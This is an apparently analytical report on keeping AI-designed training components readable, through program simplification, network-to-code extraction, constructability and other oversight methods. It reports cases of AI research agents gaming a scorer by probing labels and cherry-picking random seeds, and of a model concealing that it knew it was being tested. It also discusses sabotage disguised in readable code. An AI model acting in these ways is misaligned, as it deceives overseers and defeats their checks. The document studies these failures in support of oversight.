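Going back to an earlier revision gives up whatever the later ones gained. A developer could instead let the search produce any code, however tangled, or even a neural network, and require a readable version before adopting the result. Sometimes producing that version only requires deleting lines that do nothing. The hardest case is turning a trained network into a readable program.

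### Deleting code that does nothing

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), who found the optimiser Lion by evolving programs, report in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* that about 70% of the statements in those programs were redundant by the end of a search. They allowed this because each random edit could change only one statement, so a useless statement could be a step towards a bigger change. Their software traced how each program's outputs depended on its inputs and marked every statement that no output depended on. Removing these statements cut the programs to about a third of their length without changing their results.

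The program that became Lion still looked strange after this clean-up. It starts by limiting the size of each gradient $g$ and taking the arcsine of the result. In mathematical notation, it then computes

$$m \leftarrow 0.101\,g + 0.899\,v, \qquad v \leftarrow -0.109\,g + 1.109\,m, \qquad u = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}}$$

where $u$ is the update before weight decay. Near the end, it also sets $m$ to the hyperbolic cosine of the update.

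Algebra takes care of much of it. Dividing $m$ by $\sqrt{m^2}$ leaves only the sign of $m$, so three lines of code become one. The constant 1.109 looks meaningless, but substituting the formula for $m$ into the one for $v$ gives

$$v \leftarrow -0.109\,g + 1.109\,(0.101\,g + 0.899\,v) \approx 0.003\,g + 0.997\,v$$

which is an ordinary running average of gradients. The hyperbolic cosine does nothing, because the next step overwrites $m$ before anything reads it. The automatic check probably missed this because $m$ is one of the program's outputs.

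Lion also drops the arcsine and the limit on gradients, and uses the rounder constants 0.9 and 0.99. These changes alter what the optimiser computes, so only a new test can justify them.

That test should be harder than the one used in the search. Chen and colleagues scored candidates on jobs that took up to 20 minutes on one chip, while the target jobs could be more than 10,000 times larger. When they tested programs from two searches on a task about 500 times larger than the search task, the programs began to get worse 15% of the way through one search and 90% of the way through the other, even though the search scores kept rising.

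*DiSciPLE* (2025), a method for evolving programs that analyse scientific images, simplifies its programs during the search instead. Each program returns a list of features, which a linear regression combines into a prediction. In each round, the method drops features with low weights, then deletes every line that only those features used. This keeps the programs short, but a low weight is good evidence that a feature is unimportant only if the features are on similar scales. Dropping a feature also changes the predictions slightly, so the developer has to retest the program.

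A developer can find conditions that never affect a program's decisions by deleting one line at a time and comparing the decisions before and after. FunSearch's bin-packing program c12 contains five such conditions. Tracing outputs would not have found them, because they change a bin's score but never change which bin the program chooses.

### Choosing the simplest program that fits well

A search usually produces many programs with similar scores, and the best-scoring one may be much more complicated than the runner-up. If the search also records how simple each program is, people can ignore every program that another one beats on both score and simplicity. The remaining programs form a trade-off curve, often called a Pareto frontier.

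*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used such a curve to study rock-paper-scissors. In the study, 411 people and four language models played games of up to 300 rounds against 15 bots. The bots follow patterns, so an observant player can beat them. AlphaEvolve wrote programs to predict each kind of player's next move, and the search rewarded accurate predictions and low Halstead effort.

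The researchers then read the simplest program whose fit was within 0.005 of the best:

$$\phi^* = \text{the simplest program } \phi \text{ on the curve with } \ell(\phi) > \ell_{\max} - 0.005$$

Here $\ell$ measures how well a program predicts moves in games not used in the search. It is 1/3 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The program chosen for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, so the best program can't have scored more than 0.496. By choosing the simpler program, the researchers gave up at most about 3% of the best program's improvement over guessing.

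All the chosen programs learn which moves succeed and keep a record of the opponent's habits. They differ mainly in the size of that record.

| Player | Size of the record | What the record tracks |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | 3 | How often the opponent plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 3 × 3 | The same, for each previous move |
| GPT 5.1 | 3 × 3 × 3 | The same, for each pair of previous moves |

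Suppose a bot usually goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The smallest record shows only that it plays each move about a third of the time, while the 3 × 3 record reveals the cycle. This may explain why the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did.

Wang and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since a program can predict a player's moves without working the way the player does. They also checked the other programs on the curves for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of those that fitted well contained some record of the opponent's habits. The general finding therefore doesn't rest on a single program, but the check did not cover the more interesting claim about the size of the record.

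Reading the code also reveals a weakness that the score does not show. The program for human players recognises a win by checking whether the reward is exactly 0.3, a tenth of the 3 points a win is worth in the game. If someone entered the original point values, the program would treat every win and loss as a tie.

The researchers used the same held-out games to choose the programs and to report their fit, which probably makes the reported fit slightly too good. Nobody tested whether independent readers understood the programs. GPT 5.1's program is about 130 lines long and defines a function that it never calls, so a developer should still delete useless code after choosing a program from the curve.

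### Rewriting a learned rule by hand

When the search produces a network instead of code, somebody has to work out what the network does. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) succeeded at this in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*. They trained a small network, called learned policy optimisation (LPO), to improve on PPO, using only the simulated robot Ant and two days on four graphics chips, and then replaced it with a formula. Goldie and colleagues later used a loss term from LPO in their comparison.

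Two design decisions made it possible to recover a readable program. The researchers made the network's output depend on only two quantities, the probability ratio $r$ and the advantage $A$ (how much better an action did than expected). They also started the network close to PPO, so they only had to explain how it departed from an algorithm they already understood.

They drew a heat map of how strongly the trained rule pushes an action's probability up or down for each combination of $r$ and $A$. Two features stood out. For a good action, PPO stops pushing once the probability has risen by 20%, while LPO eases off gradually. For a bad action whose probability has already fallen a lot, LPO pushes it back up, so the agent keeps trying actions that look poor at the moment. The researchers wrote both features into a penalty,

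$$f(r, A) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{relu}\big((r-1)A - 2\tanh((r-1)A/2)\big) & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ \mathrm{relu}\big(A\ln r - 0.6\tanh(A \ln r/0.6)\big) & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

and the agent learns by increasing $rA - f(r, A)$. The slope of that expression in $r$ gives the push. A positive value means that training raises the action's probability.

| $A$ | $r$ | Push under PPO | Push under the formula |
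|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

The formula performed as well as the network on the simulated robots, and both beat PPO on most of them. The formula leaves out sharp spikes that appeared near $r = 1$ in the network's heat map. Adding them did not help, and Lu and colleagues suspect that they were mostly a side effect of the network's design.

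The method depends on seeing the whole rule at once. A flat map can show only two quantities, and the researchers used few inputs partly because more would have made the analysis harder. The optimiser OPEN has 20 inputs, so covering every pair would take 190 maps, and none of them would show an effect that depends on three inputs together. Symbolic distillation failed on the version of OPEN without memory.

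### MIPS

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers (the hidden state) from each step to the next. Their system, MIPS, works like this:

1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest that solves the task perfectly.
2. It tidies the weights without changing what the network does. Multiplying the hidden state by any invertible matrix, and adjusting the weights to compensate, gives a network that looks different but behaves the same. MIPS uses this freedom to get as many zeros and whole numbers as it can.
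3. It looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states. If a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values are $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It turns the network into lookup tables over those numbers and searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce them.

The tidying makes a big difference to the reader. Without it, MIPS wrote this update for a network that adds up the last five numbers:

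```
next_a = -b + c + 190
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
next_c = b - e + 8
next_d = -b + e - x + 472
next_e = a + b - e - 187
```

With it, the update simply stores the last five numbers, and a final line adds them:

```
next_a = x
next_b = a
next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d
```

Both programs give the right totals, but only a very patient reader would discover that from the top one.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model of the time, solved 30 when given only examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. For binary addition, MIPS recovered the method that children learn for decimal numbers, with a variable for the carried digit. The researchers then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

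All the failures occurred in extraction, because Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, and addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. In some failed tasks, noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no formula fit exactly, although a person could still see the rule. In others, the network stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot decode.

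Larger problems quickly become impractical. To decode $b$ bits, MIPS tries all $(2^b)!$ ways of matching $2^b$ clusters of hidden states to strings of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

### The Discrete Transformer

A program is easier to extract from a network whose parts each do one simple job. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a transformer of this kind in *Weights to Code*. An attention head copies a single number from somewhere in the sequence, and a tiny network combines two numbers into one. Early in training, each part can blend many inputs. A setting called the temperature then falls steadily, which forces each part to use only particular inputs.

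After training, software checks whether each head always looks back a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest number in a window. It fits a formula to each tiny network, then works backwards from the output to assemble a Python program, leaving out parts with negligible weights. Extraction takes from a few minutes to several tens of minutes.

The raw result can still be hard to read. One program reports whether exactly one of the last two bits is a 1:

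```
V3 = ((V1 - 0.41) * ((V0 - 0.41) * 3.57)) - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

`V0` is the current bit, and `V1` and `V2` both hold the previous one. Multiplying out and rounding gives $x + y - 2xy$, which a reader can check by trying all four pairs of bits.

The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. They also closely matched five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot handle. Accuracy was only 0.67 on division by three and 0.02 on motion in a magnetic field. On binary addition it was 0.99, so the program sometimes adds wrongly and has not captured the rule, which MIPS recovered exactly.

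Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some of the transformer's power for readability. Collecting information from many positions may take more layers as the sequence gets longer, and parts with two inputs could not learn a rule that depends on three bits together. The models in the main results had one or two layers and mostly handled sequences of ten items. Larger models produced redundant code. A four-layer model's program for simulating a spring was 96 lines long, although a penalty on the output weights cut that to 34.

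No extraction method described here has come close to working on a language model or a learned reward. Language models translated a Breakout network exactly into Python, but a language model had also written that network.

### Checking the readable version against the original

The simplest check is to run both versions on inputs that played no part in the search or the extraction, and count how often they differ. If they agree on all of $n$ random inputs, the true rate of disagreement $p$ is probably below about $3/n$, because a higher rate would have produced at least one disagreement 95% of the time:

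$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Agreement on 10,000 inputs suggests that the two versions disagree on less than 0.03% of inputs. That may be enough for a filter that judges each document separately. An optimiser needs a stricter test, because small differences can build up over a long training run. The developer should train several models with each version and compare the results.

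Tests on random inputs also provide little evidence about how a program behaves outside the training range. The Discrete Transformer's program for a running total fetches a number from exactly nine places back, apparently because the training data always listed ten inputs before the outputs. With twelve inputs, the program would fetch the wrong number, but it would still pass every test in the original format. A reviewer should look for constants like this one and write tests that vary whatever they depend on, such as length, scale or the number of training steps.

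When the readable version disagrees with the original, the readable version may be the correct one. If noise corrupts a few entries in one of MIPS's lookup tables, the simple rule a person sees in the table is more accurate than the table itself. Where there is an independent standard, as there is for addition, the developer can look up the right answer. A data filter or a reward formula has no such standard, so people have to examine the disputed cases and decide which version they want.

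If the readable version performs as well as the network on new tasks, as LPO's formula did, the developer should use it and remove the network from the recipe, even if the two sometimes give different outputs. If it performs worse, the inputs where their outputs differ may show what it is missing. The developer can then add the missing feature and test again, or accept the lower performance.

The developer should not keep running the network while filing the formula as its documentation. Reviewers would then be reading something other than what the computers run, as with HingeEBM's printed formula. The danger is greatest for rare behaviour. For example, if a network treats documents containing a certain phrase differently, a formula fitted to ordinary documents will probably miss this. Replacing the network with the formula would remove the odd behaviour, but if the network stays in use,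 the formula falsely reassures reviewers.

### Is it cheaper to restrict the search from the start?

Searching freely means paying for a search and a conversion, and possibly for another search if the conversion fails. Let $S_f$ be the cost of the free search, $X$ the cost of attempting a conversion, $q$ the chance that it works, and $S_r$ the cost of a search restricted to readable code. The expected cost of the free route is

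$$S_f + X + (1 - q)\,S_r$$

This is less than $S_r$ only if $S_f + X < q\,S_r$. MIPS succeeded on about half of its tasks, most of which have short, known solutions. At that rate, the free search and the conversion together would have to use less than half the resources of a restricted search. For most parts of a training recipe, the chance of success is probably lower.

Searching with networks and recovering a program afterward can still be worth the money if it leads to a better program, since people may learn something from a network that they would not have tried in code. LPO is the best example, though even its advantage is doubtful. Goldie and colleagues later used a language model to produce a program for the same loss term, and it beat the networks on new tasks without anyone having to decode a network.

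Even when the search is restricted to code, the result still needs cleaning up. Lion's search produced only programs and used about 3,000 TPU-days, and people still had to simplify the result and retest it. Deleting useless lines and choosing from the trade-off curve take little compute by comparison, so a developer should do both after any search. Extracting a program from a network makes more sense as a fallback for components with a handful of inputs, when a search over code has failed.

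Unlike a restricted search, a free search also tempts the developer to use the opaque component without converting it. If that component beats everything else, each week spent converting it looks like a delay, and the pressure to make an exception will grow. A rule that permits free search should therefore keep the opaque version out of production training until a readable one has passed its tests. It should also set a deadline for the conversion, after which the developer has to use the best readable program available.

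## Choosing between this rule and other ways of overseeing AI-designed AI

Developers would not have to convert networks into programs if they built AI systems as plain code from the start. Segerie and Gédéon, of the French AI safety organisation Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, proposed this in April 2024. Their essay, *Constructability*, in effect argues for the strictest version of a code-only rule, though they call the idea speculative.

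### Building AI through pull requests

A pull request is a proposed code change that other programmers review before it joins a shared codebase. Segerie and Gédéon want language models to build AI systems this way:

1. Developers confine a powerful coding model to a laboratory, because they cannot be sure that it is safe.
2. The model starts from a simple program and proposes one feature or correction at a time.
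3. Other language models review each change, automatic tests check the parts, and developers try the program in a simulated world.
4. People audit the code and delete any dangerous skills. Only then do they release the program, which learns nothing new afterwards.

The products would be narrow systems that work together. A household robot, for instance, would have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. Where plain code proves too hard, developers could use small neural networks for single tasks.

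The feasibility argument starts with Stockfish, a chess program that used no deep learning before 2020. Between versions 1 and 10, its code stayed at about 14,000 lines while its Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, rose from 2,748 to 3,528. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent can expect to win this share of the points:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

With $D = 780$, the share is 98.9%, so a program can improve enormously without giving reviewers more lines to read. But chess has exact rules and an easy test for every change. Stockfish's developers also added a neural network in 2020 because it made the program even stronger.

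Another example concerns rewards. Researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements, and the flip was more elegant than the one produced by a reward formula they wrote by hand in two hours. Later, Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward formulas, outperformed human experts while keeping the formulas short. This is encouraging for replacing learned rewards with code, although a backflip is much easier to measure than kindness or honesty.

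Segerie and Gédéon also expect programming labour to become very cheap. They cite a forecast that by 2030 one AI developer could run enough copies of its model to do 1.8 million years of human work, three times their estimate of the effort behind Google's codebase. By comparison, IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took about 15 people five years to build. On Segerie and Gédéon's view, plain code may have failed at Go and image recognition only because people program slowly.

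Even a program written in readable code could be too large to understand. By one estimate, someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts, which would take 100 million lines of code at 10 lines each. If reviewers read 400 lines an hour for six hours a day, 167 of them could finish in a year, but each would have read only 0.6% of the program and nobody would know how all of it worked.

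Segerie and Gédéon say the central uncertainty is whether general, human-like ability requires a densely connected network or can come from separate, explainable parts. They built a small prototype to explore this. It recognises daisies by combining a petal detector and a disk detector into a flower-head detector, then adding detectors for leaves and stems. It was right 76% of the time on a balanced set of pictures, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for a single network of similar size. When they swapped the petal detector for another they had trained separately, accuracy barely changed, so the parts were replaceable. However, they had to sort the training images by hand because the language models they tried were too unreliable. Every detector was also a trained network, so the prototype tested whether a classifier can be split into parts, not whether plain code can do the job.

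### Objections in the replies

One reader brought up the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. A clever author can disguise sabotage as an ordinary mistake, so reviewers must rule out every bug to rule out sabotage. The reader suggested strict limits on which programming constructs are allowed, like those that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory sets for its C code. The objection about disguised sabotage applies to every version of the code-only rule if the research system might be hostile. Readability makes honest code easier to check, but it protects much less against an author who knows what reviewers overlook.

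Another reader thought the plan was already part of leading laboratories' strategy, which is to confine a mostly trustworthy model and ask it what to do next. Segerie and Gédéon replied that their approach differs because it produces many specialised systems whose interactions people can see, and because both people and machines check the code. A third reader pointed out that anyone who uses an AI tool to write a text-matching pattern instead of using a trained classifier is already applying this approach on a small scale.

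Segerie and Gédéon list possible goals, from a program that screens job applications without using protected characteristics to a plain-code replacement for a future GPT model. They favour something in between, such as a household robot, and consider a fully autonomous general AI too dangerous even if people can read its code. They admit that their safety argument is weaker than their feasibility argument. The safety argument assumes that countries will agree to keep powerful AI inside laboratories and that the coding model will not deceive its auditors in a very subtle way.

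### The Bitter Lesson

Many AI researchers would expect constructability to fail for a reason the computer scientist Richard Sutton gives in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so an approach that depends on human insight may win for a few years and then lose. He notes that the chess methods that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game.

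Segerie and Gédéon reply that the lesson favours computation and search, which need not mean deep learning. Their plan would use a great deal of computing to search for better code, so the reply is fair as far as writing the code goes. Reviewing the code is harder, because human reading speed does not increase every year as computing power does. A plain-code system that can contain only what people have reviewed will therefore grow more slowly than one without that limit.

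The milder versions of the rule fit Sutton's lesson much better. He advises researchers to build in only the methods that can discover the contents of minds, not the contents themselves, which are endlessly complex. A training recipe is such a method. It can be short and readable while the complexity ends up in the weights, where the mildest version of the rule allows it. The stricter version is more open to Sutton's objection, because it also stops developers from using machine learning to find the discovery method itself. DiscoRL, a learned update rule, improved as it trained in more environments, as Sutton's argument would predict, but learned optimisers have so far not displaced Adam.

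The lesson is a generalisation about performance, so someone who accepts it completely could still think a slower system is worth having if people can check it.

### Would human partners add anything?

*The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) applies Sutton's argument to science. Carter, a computational biologist, recalls a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers defeated grandmasters and supercomputers. Twelve years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in under four hours and beat everyone, and from then on a human partner had nothing to add. Carter expects partnerships between scientists and AI to be just as short-lived, and thinks real breakthroughs may require giving up some human understanding.

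The chess comparison is about whether a person improves the next move. A reviewer of AI research has a different job, such as noticing that a research system has changed what the next model gets rewarded for. That reviewer could prevent a disaster without improving any benchmark score.

Carter opposes slowing down and proposes a "translation layer", software that explains AI findings to human researchers, along with new archives where people can question those findings. These tools would also help reviewers under a code-only rule. The essay is less convincing about why anyone would pay for them. Carter says people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret, but also mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. AI research is even easier to deploy without understanding, since a company can run an unexplained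 kernel or training recipe immediately. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to wait for a translation, which is an argument for requiring one.

A translation also has to describe what the computer runs. HingeEBM's printed formula left out part of the model, and a more fluent explanation could also leave something out.

### Joint research by people and AI

Weston and Foerster (2025), researchers at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, disagree with Carter about how much people can contribute. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they want developers to build AI that does research with people instead of replacing them. People and AI would choose problems, design and run experiments, and analyse the errors together. Developers would create benchmarks for how well a model collaborates on research, then train models to do better on them, much as they did with coding.

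Weston and Foerster predict faster discovery of major new ideas, more transparency and more control over the direction of research. Their position paper has no experiments, so all three gains are conjectures. The prediction of faster discovery looks the weakest, because it depends on people and AI continuing to have complementary skills, and Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people at more and more tasks. They also expect the process to end in a system that can improve itself, although they want people to remain part of every kind of decision.

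The experiment by Oertel and colleagues gives the claim about transparency some indirect support. People missed fewer faults in code they had written with a chatbot than in code they had never seen. Taking part in the work therefore seems to help people check it, although the benefit probably shrinks as they hand more of the work to an agent.

Joint human-AI research and a code-only rule would make up for each other's weaknesses. A researcher who helped design an experiment knows what the code is for, unlike a reviewer who receives only the finished diff. The rule gives the researcher readable code to inspect when the AI partner has done most of the work. Weston and Foerster list the interpretability of modifications as an open problem for systems that rewrite their own algorithms, but do not propose a required format.

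### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researchers

How well people can check automated research today is partly an empirical matter. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a useful test in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), from Anthropic. They asked AI agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker model's error-prone labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the performance gap recovered,

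$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

where $a$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak labels, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $a_{\text{true}}$ is what the strong model achieves with correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and correct labels give 80%, for example, a method that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods for judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top ideas on a production model, Sonnet 4, and it improved the score by half a point, which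 was within the noise.

The agents' ideas were mostly easy to state. One method trains the strong model on the half of the examples that the weak model is most confident about, then on all of them with smaller steps. Another, which the researchers describe as alien, mainly favours examples whose labels match those of similar examples, with similarity determined by the strong model's internal signals. The code's complexity grew early in the search, then levelled off while the scores kept rising.

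Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas remain understandable for now, and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports a code-only rule, since it suggests that reviewing research of this kind under the rule would currently take reviewers little time. But this is the impression of experts who designed the task, and they did not test independent readers. They also expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if developers reward only results, and suggest training the agents to be legible.

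The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. A reviewer could recognise this trick in the submission script. Agents also tried many random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) and kept the one that scored best. This is much harder to see in the finished code, because hundreds of attempts may leave only one harmless-looking number. The reviewer also needs the log of failed attempts, or a fresh dataset to repeat the test on.

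Work on easily scored problems is also the easiest to check. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary empirical science, but that conceptual research is harder to judge because people must rely more on thinking it through. In a follow-up to the Anthropic work, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that agents significantly reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy. Those agents proposed training data as well as training methods, so a reviewer who read only their code would have missed part of what they delivered.

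### What each method tells an overseer

Overseers can learn from a readable recipe how developers made a model, but not what the training produced. They have three main ways to study the trained model itself.

| Method | Earliest point at which it can warn | What the overseer learns | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the recipe | Before training | What developers changed and what they reward | What the model learned from its data |
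| Testing behaviour | Once part of the training is done | What the model does in the situations tested | Untested situations, and models that notice the test |
| Reading visible reasoning | When the model works on a task | Plans and motives that the model writes down | Thinking that it does not write down |
| Interpreting weights and internal signals | Once part of the training is done | Some of what the model represents but does not say | Most of the mechanism, and errors in the interpretation |

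If people could fully interpret an AI's weights, they could read the finished AI directly and would have less need for a code-only rule. But the teams working on this have narrowed their goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable practical results. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly aimed to break networks into understandable components and explain how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour as it happens and finding its causes.

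Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates a model's internal signals into sentences. One language model turns a list of internal numbers into text, another tries to recover the numbers from the text alone, and training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases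 in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. Behavioural tests are less trustworthy when this happens, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual.

Nothing in the tool's training directly rewards true or readable explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic already bases monitors on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

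The milder versions of the code-only rule cannot replace interpretability, but they let a reviewer reject a bad reward before any model has learned from it.

### Combining the methods

Suppose a research system adds a small bonus to the reward for answers that sound confident. A reviewer who reads the diff can ask for the bonus to be removed before training. If the reviewer lets it through, behavioural tests may show that the new model overstates its certainty. The model may also mention in its written reasoning that firm answers score well. If it doesn't, a tool that reads its internal signals might still find signs of doubt while it writes a confident answer. With a poisoned dataset, the diff might show only a new file name, and overseers would have to rely on behavioural tests, written reasoning and internal signals.

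Readable changes also help developers find the cause when a model misbehaves and the previous version did not. They can retrain with half of the changes, see whether the problem remains, and keep halving the list. This requires a list of separate, readable changes. With 64 changes, the search takes about six training runs, as long as a single change is responsible and its effect shows up each time. Those runs would be very expensive for a large model, but developers may be able to reproduce the problem in a small one. Interpretability tools can shorten the search by suggesting what triggered the behaviour.

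Combining oversight methods improves safety most when they fail for different reasons. If code review misses 40% of a certain kind of fault and behavioural tests miss 30%, together they miss 12% if their failures are unrelated, but as much as 30% if both tend to miss the same faults. Behavioural tests and visible reasoning share a weakness because a model that notices a test could adjust both its actions and its written reasoning. Reading the training recipe does not depend on the trained model's cooperation, although the system that wrote the recipe may be just as untrustworthy.

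### Who pays for the rule

Under a code-only rule, the developer accepts lower performance and delays and pays reviewers' wages, while much of the benefit goes to everyone who might be harmed by a poorly understood AI. CSET expects competition to push companies to automate research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. It also expects automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can read and to leave people less time to read them.

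Companies might want a common rule that none of them would adopt alone. Suppose review delays each model by a month. A company that adopts the rule by itself falls a month behind its rivals. If they all adopt it, customers wait a month longer, but no company falls behind.

Even a shared rule would affect companies unequally. Large companies can hire reviewers more easily, and a company that depends on an opaque learning rule would lose more than one that uses Adam. A company in a country without the rule would lose nothing. The mildest version of the rule is the most likely to remain in place under competition, because it reduces performance the least.

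### Checking compliance

An auditor could start by comparing the files a training run loads with the company's list of approved artifacts. This would expose an undeclared file of weights, but not weights hidden in an approved program.

To check whether the company used the approved recipe, the auditor could take a saved copy of the half-trained model, repeat a short stretch of training with the approved code and data, and compare the resulting weights with the company's. The auditor would have to allow for small rounding differences, which are normal on parallel hardware. If the company had used other code in 5% of the stretches, repeating 45 stretches chosen at random would give about a 90% chance of including at least one where it did.

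Checking that people understood the code requires testing them. An auditor could ask reviewers to predict what a program they recently approved will do with new inputs. Staffing records would also help. If ten reviewers approved 50,000 lines in a six-hour day, each read more than 800 lines an hour on average, which is far too fast to find most faults.

These checks all depend on access. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside companies. An auditor would also have trouble finding a training run that the company never declared, so employees may have to report it. CSET points out that most whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, which leaves employees exposed if they report something dangerous but lawful. A legally binding code-only rule would help because employees who reported a breach would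 be reporting illegal conduct.

### Laws, standards and company policies

No laboratory, standards body or legislature appears to have adopted a code-only rule for automated AI research in 2025 or 2026, and no bill from those years appears to contain one. This finding is tentative. CSET's January 2026 list of policy options includes no such rule, but it predates most of that year's bills and does not replace a full search of legislation, standards and company policies. Companies also keep many internal rules private.

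According to CSET, the transparency rules in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 do little to reveal how far companies have automated their research. The EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. Automated research typically runs on internal models, so a code-only rule that applied only at public release would come too late to stop an unreadable recipe from shaping the model.

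Some teams follow parts of the rule voluntarily. YouTube's agents propose short diffs, and Anthropic requires human approval for every change to certain codebases. Several companies' safety frameworks require stronger precautions once AI can automate AI research. A company could add the mildest version of the rule to such a framework without waiting for a law, and publish which changes a person must read and how it tests whether the reader understood them.
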